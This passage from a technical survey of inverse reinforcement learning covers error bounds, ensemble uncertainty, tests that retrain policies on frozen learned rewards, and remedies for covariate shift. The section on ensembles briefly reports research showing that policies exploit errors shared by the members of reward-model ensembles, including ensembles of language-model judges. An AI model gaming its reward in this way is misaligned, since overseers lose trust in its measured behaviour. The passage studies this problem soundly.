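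With perfect coverage, both constants are 1. If step 2 is also exact, a classifier error of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 gives a bound of 1 on the reward error. If the expert takes the anchor action only 1% of the time in some state, both constants rise to 100 and the bound rises to 99, even if the states match perfectly.

Rare actions have very uncertain log-probabilities. A classifier that estimates an action's probability as 0.002 instead of 0.001 still predicts the expert almost perfectly, but its log-probability is wrong by 0.69. If this action is the anchor, the reference point for the other actions' rewards in that state, the error shifts all of those rewards. The same error at every later step would add up to 69 in the state's value. If the error is the same in every state, most of it cancels when the algorithm converts values back into rewards. But if steering left leads to well-covered states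 and steering right leads to poorly covered ones, the difference between the two actions' rewards is wrong by nearly 69.

An anchor that looks harmless can therefore be a poor choice. If an engineer fixes the reward for holding the wheel straight, the reference policy leaves the road at the first bend. The expert has no data there, so *C*_cov is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound also becomes looser when the expert rarely varies its actions. In a finite-sample version of the bound, the policy error is multiplied by √(2/*p*), where *p* is a lower limit on the action probabilities. This factor is about 14 when *p* is 0.01 and about 141 when *p* is 0.0001.

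The bound has two other limitations. It averages the error over the expert's own state-action pairs, so it doesn't restrict the reward on the hard shoulder. Also, *r*\* is the true reward only if the normalisation is correct. If the anchor is wrong, more data brings the estimate closer to the wrong reward.

In simulations with a known true reward, GenPQR was more accurate than DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies more heavily on anchor data. With 200 demonstrations and a rare anchor, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 demonstrations and a more common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. In another comparison, where the true reward depended on the action, AIRL's state-only reward had a correlation of −0.01 with the true reward, while GenPQR reached 0.72 taking only the policy from AIRL. AIRL's policy was therefore still useful even though its assumption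 about the reward was false.

In another simulation, with 20 actions, outside evidence reduced GenPQR's mean squared error from 0.443 to 0.210. The evidence was a second dataset, used to set *g*, that recorded rewards in various states but not the actions. With the exact policy and exact *g*, the error would have been 0.097, so estimating these two inputs caused about half of the remaining error.

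Comparing policies in the original environment doesn't require knowing the exact reward. GenPQR proves that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that explains the expert, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. This helps explain why more demonstrations can tighten a bound on policy loss, such as Brown's, even when the intervals for individual rewards stay wide.

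*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) derives the best achievable precision for estimating summaries of a normalised reward, and gives estimators that correct for errors in the fitted models. Like GenPQR's bound, these results address uncertainty from limited data and take the normalisation as given.

### What agreement within an ensemble means

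The simplest way to estimate uncertainty is to train the same method several times, as an ensemble, and measure how much the learned rewards differ. If the runs use the same demonstrations but different random seeds, the differences reflect initial weights, random rollouts and the order of training. Training each run on a different random sample of the demonstrations also captures some of the error from limited data. Neither procedure measures error from assumptions that all the runs share.

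Suppose every member overestimates the reward on the hard shoulder by 1, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The spread suggests a typical error of 0.5, but the average is still wrong by about 1, whether there are five members or a hundred. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves, for language models that judge answers, that averaging cancels the part of the error on which members disagree, but a policy can still exploit the part they share.

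When the reward is ambiguous, separate training runs can agree perfectly on a wrong one. In the world with states A and B, every IQ-Learn run would return the same zero reward, even if the true reward was the uneven one. An ensemble of ideal GAIL discriminators would also agree everywhere the expert goes, because each would output 0.5, an uninformative value that *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) also describes.

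Disagreement between learned rewards can also be misleading. Two AIRL rewards may differ only by potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policy. Converting them to EPIC's canonical form before measuring the spread would remove this difference. GAIL's discriminators are harder to compare because each is trained to distinguish the expert from a different policy.

The best evidence on shared errors comes from reward models for language, which learn from people's preferences between answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better than single models, especially when the members were pretrained separately and not just tuned separately. But policies still exploited some errors that all the members shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) concludes that ensembles work well if their members' errors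 are independent, but that the errors may not be independent when the members are tuned from the same base model.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats ensemble variance as an approximation to the uncertainty, useful only if it tracks the model's epistemic uncertainty. Nobody seems to have published a test of this for GAIL or AIRL that compares the ensemble's spread with its error against the true reward. Such a test would need to report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar states. It should also report results separately for high rewards, where IQ-MPC's errors were largest on Cheetah Run.

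### When the reward itself is random

A Bayesian posterior can be very narrow even when the reward varies greatly from one occasion to the next. Bayesian IRL usually assumes an expert who cares only about expected return, so this variation doesn't affect the expert's behaviour. The variation can show up in the demonstrations only if the expert cares about risk.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) introduces DistIRL, which learns a distribution of rewards for each state and action. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the expert's average return is at least as high as the learner's. DistIRL compares the whole distributions of returns and penalises a reward wherever the learner is more likely than the expert to exceed a given return. The learner usually maximises the average of its worst 5% of returns, which makes it risk-averse.

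In a small gridworld, a risk-averse agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. DistIRL identified both goals and the high variance at the risky one, while a Bayesian baseline missed the variance. However, the same choices would fit an expert who is indifferent to risk but values the reliable goal more, so the recovered variance depends on assuming that the expert dislikes risk.

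Wu and colleagues also applied DistIRL to recordings of mice exploring an arena and compared the learned rewards with dopamine measured in the animals' brains. The correlation between the averages was around 0.3, higher than for rewards without randomness. Dopamine is only a possible indicator of what a mouse finds rewarding, so this comparison does not test the learned rewards against a known true reward.

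On simulated robots, the researchers knew the true reward. They added rare penalties, such as a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step when Half-Cheetah ran too fast. With ten demonstrations from a risk-averse expert, DistIRL scored 3469 on Half-Cheetah, close to the expert's 3540 and well above BC's 2828. Its estimates of average return on Half-Cheetah had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. A correlation between averages can't show whether DistIRL correctly recovered the chance and size of the penalty at a single step. Wu and colleagues claim only that their method finds a reward distribution compatible with the demonstrations and their assumptions, not that it finds the one true reward.

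## How to test a reward by training a new policy on it

Engineers can test whether a learned reward is reusable by freezing it, training a new policy on it, and scoring that policy by the true reward. Gleave and colleagues note that this approach goes back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Many papers instead score the policy that learned alongside the reward, which is an easier test because the reward kept adapting to that policy. A new policy starts by acting almost at random, and the finished reward may score random behaviour incorrectly.

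McKinney, Krueger and colleagues call this a relearning failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They studied rewards learned from preferences between trajectories and found that the design of the reward model and the trajectories included in the data can affect how severe the failures are.

### The procedure and its controls

1. Freeze the reward. Save the network and stop all updates to it. For AIRL, keep only the reward term *g*. IQ-Learn's reward depends on the next state as well as the current one, as Garg and colleagues point out, so the new training run has to supply both.
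2. Start a new policy from random weights, and repeat with several random seeds. A policy that starts from the old one may never visit the states where the reward is wrong.
3. Train the new policy in the original environment until its return under the learned reward stops rising.
4. Do the same under changed dynamics, such as a car with a quicker steering rack.
5. Score every policy by the true reward. Nobody should use the true reward before this step, even to choose settings or pick the best moment to stop training.

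A low score can mean that the reward is bad or that the training algorithm failed. Wulfe and colleagues describe environments where policy learning sometimes fails or produces policies of very uneven quality. The test needs two controls in each environment, run with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps. One trains on the true reward to show what the algorithm can achieve, and the other trains on a constant reward, or on the output of an untrained network, to show what it achieves with no information about the task. The constant should have the learned reward's usual sign, because the sign alone can favour long or short episodes.

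The controls can also be used to scale the result. Suppose that on Hopper, training on the true reward leads to a return of 3,500, training on a constant reward to 1,000, and training on the learned reward to 2,000. The learned reward then produces (2,000 − 1,000)/(3,500 − 1,000), or 40%, of the true reward's improvement over the constant reward. Dividing 2,000 by 3,500 gives 57%, but that figure includes the return reached with a constant reward.

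Under changed dynamics, it is also worth running the old policy without any retraining. The table shows what the different results usually mean.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The policy trained on the true reward does badly | The algorithm can't learn the task, so the test says nothing about the learned reward |
| The learned reward does no better than a constant | The score comes from something like episode length |
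| The learned reward fails in the original environment | It is wrong at states that a new policy visits, or it is hard to optimise |
| The learned reward works in the original environment but fails under changed dynamics | It depends on the old dynamics, or the change leads to states where it is wrong |
| Under changed dynamics, the learned reward does no better than the old policy | If the true reward does better, the learned reward may only encourage copying the expert; otherwise the change was too small |
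| The learned reward comes close to the true reward in both environments | It is good enough for these two environments |

If a new policy trained on the learned reward performs poorly in the original environment, comparing its return under that reward with the demonstrations' return helps to find the cause. If the demonstrations have the higher learned return, the reinforcement learning algorithm has failed to optimise the reward. If the new policy has the higher learned return but a low true return, the reward itself is wrong, often because of reward extrapolation error.

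Training this many policies takes a lot of computation, so researchers sometimes use a test that needs less on harder tasks. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains new policies on its rewards for a maze and a simulated kitchen. For two higher-dimensional tasks, it only measures how accurately the reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. A reward like Mirage, which is wrong near a single spot, could pass that test if none of the recorded trajectories went there.

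### Retraining without changing the environment

Even in the original environment, results are mixed. *f-IRL* (2020) trained new agents to convergence on rewards that several methods had learned from one expert trajectory. The rewards from its own method and from maximum-entropy IRL produced policies close to the expert's. But *EvIL* (2024) found that rewards from conventional IRL algorithms consistently failed to produce optimal agents, although in theory they should. It also found that adding a suitable shaping bonus made retraining more efficient. Shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, so part of the problem may be that the rewards are hard to optimise.

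Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, found another cause in GAIL. They trained GAIL on Half-Cheetah and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a separate policy on the true reward and recorded its behaviour from its first attempts to its best running. The early discriminators were good at identifying poor running, but the final ones gave it higher rewards than good running. GAIL's own policy was running well by then, so the discriminator was no longer being trained on poor running and had lost the ability to identify it. A new policy starts by running poorly and gets high rewards for it.

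The DARL method averages the rewards from about 100 discriminators saved throughout training. It also penalises information in the discriminator's inputs that helps predict the next state, which should make the reward less dependent on the dynamics.

In the original environments, GAIL's jointly trained policies came within 3% of the expert's return or exceeded it on all four robots, but no new policy trained on GAIL's final reward reached the expert's level. New policies trained on DARL's reward reached that level on Half-Cheetah, Walker and Ant, but not on Hopper. DARL did better on Hopper without the penalty, perhaps because the penalty removed information that the reward needed.

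Luo and colleagues did not include a constant reward as a control. DARL's reward is always positive, which by itself encourages the policy to stay upright, so the clearest evidence for DARL comes from Half-Cheetah, where episodes can't end early.

### Disabled legs and changed gravity

Fu and colleagues ran the best-known early transfer tests. In one, they moved a wall in a maze. In another, they learned a reward from a four-legged robot, the "ant", and then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The intact ant runs sideways, but the damaged one has to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, so copying the old movements doesn't help. On the damaged ant, a new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. GAIL's old policy scored −58.8 without retraining.

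Qureshi, Yip and Boots repeated both tests with EAIRL, a successor to AIRL, in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). EAIRL's reward depends on the action as well as the state. It replaces AIRL's unrestricted shaping function with an estimate of **empowerment**, the extent to which an agent can influence what happens next. The table shows the true returns of new policies in the changed environments, averaged over five runs.

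| Reward used for training | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 | 433 |
| EAIRL | −7.01 | 348 |
| AIRL, state-only | −8.07 | 176 |
| AIRL, state-action | −19.28 | 46 |

State-only AIRL reached 41% of the true reward's score on the damaged ant, the same share as in Fu and colleagues' experiment, so Qureshi and colleagues seem to have run this baseline fairly. EAIRL reached 81%. They explain that the true reward penalises large torques, which a state-only reward can't do. Ants trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

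The scores of the jointly trained policies would have been misleading here. On the intact ant, the policy trained together with AIRL's state-action reward earned 646 and the one trained with the state-only reward earned 271. On the damaged ant, new policies trained on the state-only reward scored higher than those trained on the state-action reward.

Luo and colleagues changed gravity instead. They drew 20 values between 5.3 and 18 metres per second squared and used one in each episode. New policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, while the other learned rewards did not produce a working policy. On Half-Cheetah, the reward learned by DARL without its penalty could train a new policy under normal gravity but not under changed gravity, so a test in the original environment alone would have missed the weakness.

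They also counted how often the learned and true returns moved in the same direction from one policy update to the next. For DARL, the share was between 91% and 94%. A variant of GAIL that limits the information reaching its discriminator reached 87% on Hopper but still failed to produce a working policy. The measure ignores the size of each change, so a few large mistakes can outweigh many small improvements.

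DARL also failed clearly on Ant when Luo and colleagues changed joint damping as well as gravity. New policies trained on its reward scored much lower than GAIL's old policy did without retraining. The researchers suspect that Ant's many state and action variables make it hard to remove information about the dynamics. DARL is also sensitive to the weight of its penalty, which ranged from 0.0003 on Hopper and Walker to 1 on Ant. An engineer without the true reward would have no direct way to choose this weight.

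### Frozen rewards under action noise

Albaba and colleagues tested whether rewards learned without noise still work when random noise disturbs every action the robot takes. They learned rewards on Humanoid with RILe and AIRL, froze them, and then used them to train new policies in the noisy environment. Policies trained on RILe's reward scored 5201 with mild noise and 5196 with strong noise, compared with 5005 and 4967 for policies trained on AIRL's.

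They conclude that RILe's reward is more robust, but the scores hardly support this. RILe's lead was about 5% without noise, 4% with mild noise and 5% with strong noise, so it did not grow as noise increased. The scores without noise, 5928 and 5623, are identical to those reported for the jointly trained policies. If they are the same measurements, the comparison does not include a policy retrained in the original environment.

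A constant reward would have been a useful control here too. Humanoid's standard reward includes 5 points for every step the robot stays upright, so a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would earn about 5,000. The scores under noise could therefore come from policies that stay upright but barely walk. A policy trained on the true reward under the same noise would have shown how much higher the scores could have been.

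### Leaving the states in the demonstrations

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the return falls as changed dynamics take a policy further from the demonstrations. Their method, LowRank, learns from many experts who share an environment but have different rewards. It assumes that every expert's choices combine the same few patterns:

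$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0\mid s)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

Here π_i is the policy of expert *i* and *a*₀ is a reference action. The *k* patterns φ are the same for all experts. The weights *W* describe one expert's preferences and don't change from state to state, so LowRank can estimate them from states the expert has visited and use them to predict that expert's choices in states only other experts have visited.

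The method has four steps:

1. Fit the patterns and weights to all the experts' actions together.
2. Convert each pattern into a reward, using the same kind of calculation as GenPQR.
3. Combine these rewards according to each expert's weights.
4. Compute the best policy for each expert's reward in the new environment, whose dynamics must be known.

Step 2 runs once per pattern instead of once per expert, which made LowRank about 13 times as fast as GenPQR with 128 experts in a driving simulator. This speed depends on a shortcut that the method's guarantee doesn't cover. In 12 comparisons, the shortcut recovered the reward better than the exact calculation in five and worse in five, with no clear difference in the other two.

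The guarantee requires the experts who visit each state to have sufficiently varied preferences. If only comedy fans reach a state, their choices there reveal little about what a drama fan would do. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting data from the experts who revealed most about one combination of patterns. The error grew mainly in that combination. Deleting the same amount of data without targeting these experts affected that error less.

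They ran the transfer test in RecSim, a simulated recommendation service. At each step, a user sees ten items and either clicks one or skips them all. The state records how often the user has clicked on each of four topics, which gives 6,561 possible states. A user tires of a topic after five to eight clicks, depending on the topic, and gets no more reward from it in that episode. Four of the eight users care about one topic each, and the other four divide their interest equally between topics.

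Tran and colleagues then made each user's preferred topic appear less often. The best response is to click on other topics, which leads to combinations of clicks that the user rarely or never reached before. They computed the best policy for each learned reward and scored it as a percentage of the best return possible under the true reward. The environment is small enough to compute these policies exactly, so a low score can't come from a failure of the training algorithm.

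For each additional 10% of the policy's visits that fell outside the user's own source data, the return dropped by 17.1 percentage points for IQ-Learn and 17.6 for GenPQR. If the relationship stayed linear, a policy that spent 30% of its time in such states would lose about 51 points with IQ-Learn's reward. LowRank's return did not clearly fall. Its estimated change was +2.6 points for each additional 10%, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 8.3, so a loss of about 10 points at 30% is possible.

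IQ-Learn was competitive when the environment was unchanged. Tran and colleagues do not explain this, but a likely reason is that under the original dynamics, the best policy for IQ-Learn's reward is the learned copy of the user's behaviour, whatever the true reward is. The policy also stays mostly in states that the user's data covers. BC was competitive too, even though it has no reward, so a good score in the unchanged environment shows only that a method has copied the user well.

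The table shows why the methods differ once the environment changes. It gives the correlation between learned and true rewards at states that appear only in other experts' data. The data contain 500 decisions from each of eight experts.

| Method | Driving | Four-room grid | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowRank | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GenPQR | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

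With 10,000 decisions per expert, the methods that learn from one expert at a time nearly caught up in the driving simulator, but not in the other two environments. In RecSim, more recordings of the same user add little because tiredness keeps that user from reaching the same states in every recording.

Two of the researchers had helped develop GenPQR, so poor tuning probably does not explain its losses. But the slopes of 17 points come from an environment that suits the test unusually well. Tran and colleagues did not run the transfer test in the driving simulator or the four-room grid, partly because realistic changes there did not lead to enough unfamiliar states. They also normalised the true rewards the way LowRank and GenPQR assume, so the experiments test missing data much more than reward ambiguity.

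### How a reward error spreads in the new environment

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how an error in the learned reward affects planning in a new environment. The learned reward enters the soft Bellman equation for that environment, marked here by the subscript 2. If the reward is wrong by a small amount Δ*r* and everything else is exact, the resulting error in the soft Q-function *Q*₂ is approximately

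$$\Delta Q_2(s,a)\approx\Delta r(s,a)+\gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta Q_2(s',a')]$$

with *a′* chosen by the best policy for the new environment. The reward error enters again at every step and adds up along that policy's path, not along the expert's. An error of 0.05 at every step adds up to 5 at γ₂ = 0.99.

The reward error has two sources. The demonstrations give only an estimate of the original dynamics, and the fitted function may not exactly solve its Bellman equation, which leaves a **residual**. The usual two-stage approach freezes the learned reward and carries both errors into the second stage. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for the two environments together. They prove that this removes the residual's direct effect on *Q*₂, so a small residual does much less harm. The coupled approach doesn't remove the error from limited data about the original dynamics.

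They tested both approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The new environment differed from the original in its dynamics, discount factor and entropy weight. They used 2,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 from the new environment, and the reward for giving no treatment served as the anchor.

With the lowest entropy weight, the coupled approach reduced the mean squared error in *Q*₂ from 5.41 to 3.17, and the error in the state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But the policy's regret, the return it lost compared with the best policy, fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

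These results are compatible because a policy depends on the differences between the values of actions. If every treatment for a patient looks 9 points better than it is, the choice of treatment stays the same, but the forecast for the patient is wrong. Nearly all of the two-stage approach's value error was of this kind. The coupled approach is therefore more useful to a hospital deciding whether a policy is good enough to use than to one that only needs to find the policy.

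The accuracy of the reward was an even worse guide to how well the policy performed. A variant of the coupled approach had a mean squared reward error of 18.6, more than three times the two-stage approach's 5.6, yet the variant's regret was 0.168. Much of its reward error came from the no-treatment action, which affects the estimated rewards of all the other treatments.

### Will the results hold outside simulators?

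In all the transfer experiments described here, the expert was a program that had optimised a known reward. The sizes of the effects probably won't carry over to human experts. How far a return falls depends on how much the environment changes and how many of the new states the demonstrations already cover, and the researchers controlled both.

The successes are also less likely than the failures to carry over to real behaviour. They often relied on assumptions the researchers built into the simulation, such as a correct anchor or experts who share a few patterns of preference. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their method on real behaviour. The failures come from forgetting, missing data and ambiguous rewards, which can also occur with human demonstrations. People also choose less consistently than a trained policy and may change their goals, so rewards learned from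 them could well fail more often.

An engineer can't carry out the last step of the test with a human driver, but can check whether the reward predicts the driver's behaviour in a changed environment. After learning a reward from drives in one car, the engineer records the same driver in a car with quicker steering, once the driver is used to it. A new policy trained on the reward in a simulator of the second car should drive much as the person does if the reward transfers. If the new policy predicts the new recordings no better than the old one does, the test provides no evidence of transfer.

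This version still needs a control for the training algorithm, which can use a hand-written reward for staying in the lane in place of the true reward. It also depends on the simulator, because training a new policy on a public road would be unsafe. The recordings can't show how the driver judges situations they avoid in both cars, so someone should also watch the new policy drive. An observer can spot faults such as driving on the hard shoulder without a formula for good driving.

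## How to choose a remedy

A failed retraining test shows that a policy or reward needs repair, but not which repair it needs. Expert labels on unfamiliar states can stop a cloned policy from drifting, but they can't show which of two equally good explanations of the expert's behaviour is true. A penalty on unfamiliar states keeps a policy away from errors in the reward, but also from good behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

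### Expert labels on the learner's own states

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) is the most direct remedy for drift if the expert is still available. It starts from a cloned policy and repeats three steps:

1. The policy drives, and the engineer records the states it reaches.
2. The expert names the right action for each of these states.
3. The engineer adds the answers to all the earlier data and trains the policy again.

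If the car drifts 80 centimetres from the centre, DAgger's next round of training includes a correct steering angle for that position. With *T* = 100, ε = 0.001 and a recoverability constant *u* of 1, DAgger's worst-case loss is 0.1 points, compared with 10 for BC.

Labelling states for DAgger takes the expert a lot of work. An hour of driving at ten steps a second contains 36,000 states, and a human has to label them with steering angles without feeling how the car responds. The partly trained policy also has to control the car while it still makes mistakes. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, point out that access to the expert is often a strong assumption. The corrections for coding agents avoid labelling single steps by letting the expert take over and finish the attempt. DAgger doesn't produce a reward, and it can't help with mistakes that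 even the expert couldn't undo.

### A penalty on disagreement

Brantley and colleagues propose DRIL, which needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. It first trains several policies by BC, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations. These policies tend to agree where the expert's data is dense and to disagree elsewhere. For example, at a familiar position, five policies might give "steer left" probabilities of 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, with a variance of 0.001. At 80 centimetres, they might give 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, with a variance of 0.1.

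Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to avoid states with high variance, while BC updates keep its actions close to the expert's. The reward is +1 for a step whose variance is within the normal range for the demonstrations and −1 otherwise. This reward stays fixed during training, unlike GAIL's.

The worst-case loss is 3*u*κε*T*. The constant κ is small if the demonstrations cover some region well and the policies disagree strongly outside it. For a three-state task on which BC's loss can grow with the square of the horizon, Brantley and colleagues calculate that κ is at most 12. With *u* = 1, the bound is 36ε*T*, which is lower than BC's ε*T*² on tasks of more than 36 steps.

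In 500 trials of this task, with horizons of up to 500 steps, BC's loss was low on average but very high in some trials, while DRIL's stayed low in all of them. DRIL also beat BC on most of six Atari games. On six continuous-control tasks it did about as well as BC, except on Walker, where it was better with one to five demonstrations. BC matched the expert on several of these tasks with only three demonstrations, so there was little drift to correct. DRIL's reward of +1 for each familiar step may also have helped on Walker by encouraging the robot to stay upright.

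DRIL's penalty may be low for a bad action that the demonstrator sometimes takes. In one of Brantley and colleagues' examples, the demonstrator takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at a junction. Both turns are then familiar, so a policy that always takes the wrong one could escape the penalty. The BC updates prevent this by keeping the wrong turn rare. DRIL has no such protection if all the cloned policies agree on a bad action in an unfamiliar state, because their agreement makes the penalty low.

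### Stopping in unfamiliar situations

The same disagreement can trigger a stop or a request for help while the finished policy is running. Brantley and colleagues mention an earlier variant of DAgger that uses an ensemble's variance to decide when to ask the expert, so that fewer unsafe situations arise. This approach suits an engineer who has no simulator but can hand control to a person.

The threshold is difficult to set. If the policy stops whenever disagreement exceeds its 99th percentile on the demonstrations, 1% of ordinary steps will trigger a stop. At ten steps a second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds on average, although the alarms would come in clusters. Reducing this to one false alarm an hour would require a threshold that only one ordinary step in 36,000 exceeds, and a few thousand recorded steps are too few to estimate that threshold.

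The policy also has to stop before the mistake becomes irreversible. At Cliff, the fatal action occurs in the starting state, which every demonstration contains, so a test for unfamiliar states gives no warning. On a motorway, stopping may itself be dangerous. And stopping doesn't teach the policy how to handle the situation that made it stop, so someone still has to record the right behaviour afterwards.

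### Reweighting unbalanced recordings

Sometimes the recordings contain every relevant situation, but in the wrong proportions. Suppose 90% of the recorded steps come from motorways and 10% from towns, while the car will spend half its time in each. A policy whose error rate is 1% on motorways and 20% in towns averages 2.9% on the recordings and 10.5% in use.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, treat this problem with a method called DrilDICE. It trains the policy against the least favourable plausible mixture of states:

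$$\min_\pi\max_d\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[\ell_\pi(s)]-\alpha\,D(d\,\|\,d_{\mathrm{data}})$$

Here ℓ_π(*s*) is the policy's error in state *s*, and *D* measures how far the mixture *d* departs from the recorded one. Some policy must also be able to produce *d* under the environment's dynamics. Without these limits, the maximisation could put all the weight on a single difficult state. The maximisation gives weights for ordinary BC, which needs neither the expert nor a simulator.

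In a gridworld with four rooms, Seo and colleagues raised one room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%, which left fewer examples from the other rooms. On a scale where the expert scores 100, BC averaged 55 and DrilDICE averaged 80 over each method's worst quarter of episodes. They then unbalanced recordings of three simulated robots in six ways each, and DrilDICE had the highest average in 17 of the 18 cases. When 90% of the Walker data came from states near a typical one, DrilDICE scored 78 and BC scored 30.

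Reweighting can't replace missing data. In another test, Seo and colleagues took nearly all the recorded steps from late in each run, with about a one in 100,000 chance that a step came from the first tenth. On Half-Cheetah, DrilDICE scored 5.7 and BC 2.4, compared with 77 and 73 when most of the steps came from early in the run. For the same reason, no reweighting can teach a car to recover from 80 centimetres if no recording contains that position. Seo and colleagues also exclude changed dynamics and noisy expert actions from the problems they treat.

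### Cautious learning from fixed recordings

An engineer who can't use the real environment can learn a model of its dynamics and train the policy in that model. Both the reward and the model may be wrong in regions the data doesn't cover. The methods below all discourage the policy from entering those regions, but they do so in different parts of the algorithm.

CLARE accounts for model uncertainty in the reward. Yue and colleagues train a model made of several networks to predict the next state, using both expert and lower-quality recordings, and judge where it is reliable from the networks' uncertainty estimates. They then alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. Each reward update raises the reward on recorded steps where the model is reliable, including steps from the lower-quality data, and lowers it on steps the policy takes inside the model. Expert steps where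 the model is unreliable don't get the usual increase.

With 5,000 expert steps and 5,000 random ones on Walker, CLARE scored 2,874, IQ-Learn 257 and BC 18. The comparison with BC exaggerates CLARE's advantage, because BC probably copied the random actions too. With 10,000 expert steps, BC scored 1,666. On expert data alone, CLARE did much better than BC on all four robots, but on Half-Cheetah it scored only 4,975, less than half the demonstrations' score of 10,749.

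Yue and colleagues also trained a new policy in the real environment on CLARE's final reward. The policy learned well, and more steadily than one trained on the true reward. They attribute this to the learned reward's penalty on risky states. They didn't change the dynamics, so the result doesn't show that the reward would transfer to different dynamics.

When the discount factor γ is close to 1, the bound on the loss is useful only if the model is very accurate. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the average loss per step can't exceed 2. The bound multiplies the model's average error, measured by total variation, by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 at γ = 0.99. An average error of just over 0.01 therefore puts the bound above 2, which makes it useless.

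*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the penalty for model uncertainty separate from the reward. Its method looks for the reward *r* that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable, assuming that the expert maximises *r* + *U* inside the learned model. The penalty *U* becomes more negative as the model's uncertainty grows. The paper proves that the model's training data has to cover only the state-action pairs that the expert visits, rather than the whole environment. The proof guarantees a good fit to the expert's actions, but it does not guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

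Zeng and colleagues' method did better on Half-Cheetah when the model's data had better coverage. It scored 7,641 with data from a partly trained policy and 11,231 when expert data was added, close to the expert's 12,175. CLARE scored 623 on the same mixed data. Zeng and colleagues explain that CLARE imitates the whole mixture, so it fails when expert steps are a small share. In Yue and colleagues' own mixed tests of CLARE, half the steps came from the expert. On Hopper, with data from the partly trained policy, Zeng and colleagues' method scored 2,453, behind BC, CLARE and a third baseline.

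If *U* is kept separate from the reward *r*, an engineer who reuses only *r* loses the uncertainty penalty. Zeng and colleagues got good results when they tested *r* on a second dataset, but the algorithm that trained the new policy added its own uncertainty penalty.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build caution into the dynamics model. They estimate the reward and the expert's beliefs about the dynamics together, with a prior on how accurate those beliefs are. If the prior strongly favours accuracy, training makes the model match the recordings where they exist and be as unfavourable to the learner as possible elsewhere. In the lane example, the model would predict that driving onto the hard shoulder ends badly, because no recording contradicts this.

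The advantage of Wei and colleagues' method is that nobody has to design a penalty. One of its two versions was best in six of nine combinations of robot and dataset, and nearly best in two. Both versions were clearly worse than Zeng and colleagues' method on Half-Cheetah with data that covered little of the expert's behaviour. Wei and colleagues suspect the worst-case model was too conservative there. The more exact version also trained unstably, alternating between near-optimal and mediocre performance.

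### Rewards that are neutral or low away from the data

Another approach is to give the reward a known value in unfamiliar states. Watson, Huang and Heess, in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, build such a reward from a cloned policy *q*:

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}$$

Here *p* chooses actions uniformly at random, and α is a positive constant. With 20 steering angles, for example, *p* is 0.05 for each. If the cloned policy gives the expert's usual angle a probability of 0.6 and splits the rest equally among the others, then at α = 1 the reward is log 12, or about 2.5, for the usual angle and about −0.9 for each of the others. In unfamiliar states *q* should equal *p*, so the reward is 0 for every angle.

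Reinforcement learning then improves the cloned policy with an entropy weight lower than α. The weight must be lower because at α every state would have a value of 0, and the car would gain nothing by returning to the lane. With a weight of α/2, each step in the familiar state above is worth about 1.0, while a step in an unfamiliar state is still worth 0.

Watson and colleagues trained policies in a small gridworld without wind, then tested them with random wind. In a task with one goal and one forbidden square, the expert's return with wind was 0.052. Their method scored 0.044, GAIL scored 0.043, and behavioral cloning and IQ-Learn each scored 0.002. All four had matched the expert's return of 1.237 without wind, so testing only without wind would not have revealed the difference.

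The method depends heavily on its first step. Ordinary networks don't return to the uniform policy away from the data, so Watson and colleagues had to use a special final layer, which only approximates this behaviour. If a policy cloned from many demonstrations couldn't solve the task, their method couldn't either. They also say they aren't trying to find the true reward. Their reward is essentially log *q*, so, like IQ-Learn's, it encourages the same actions even after the dynamics change.

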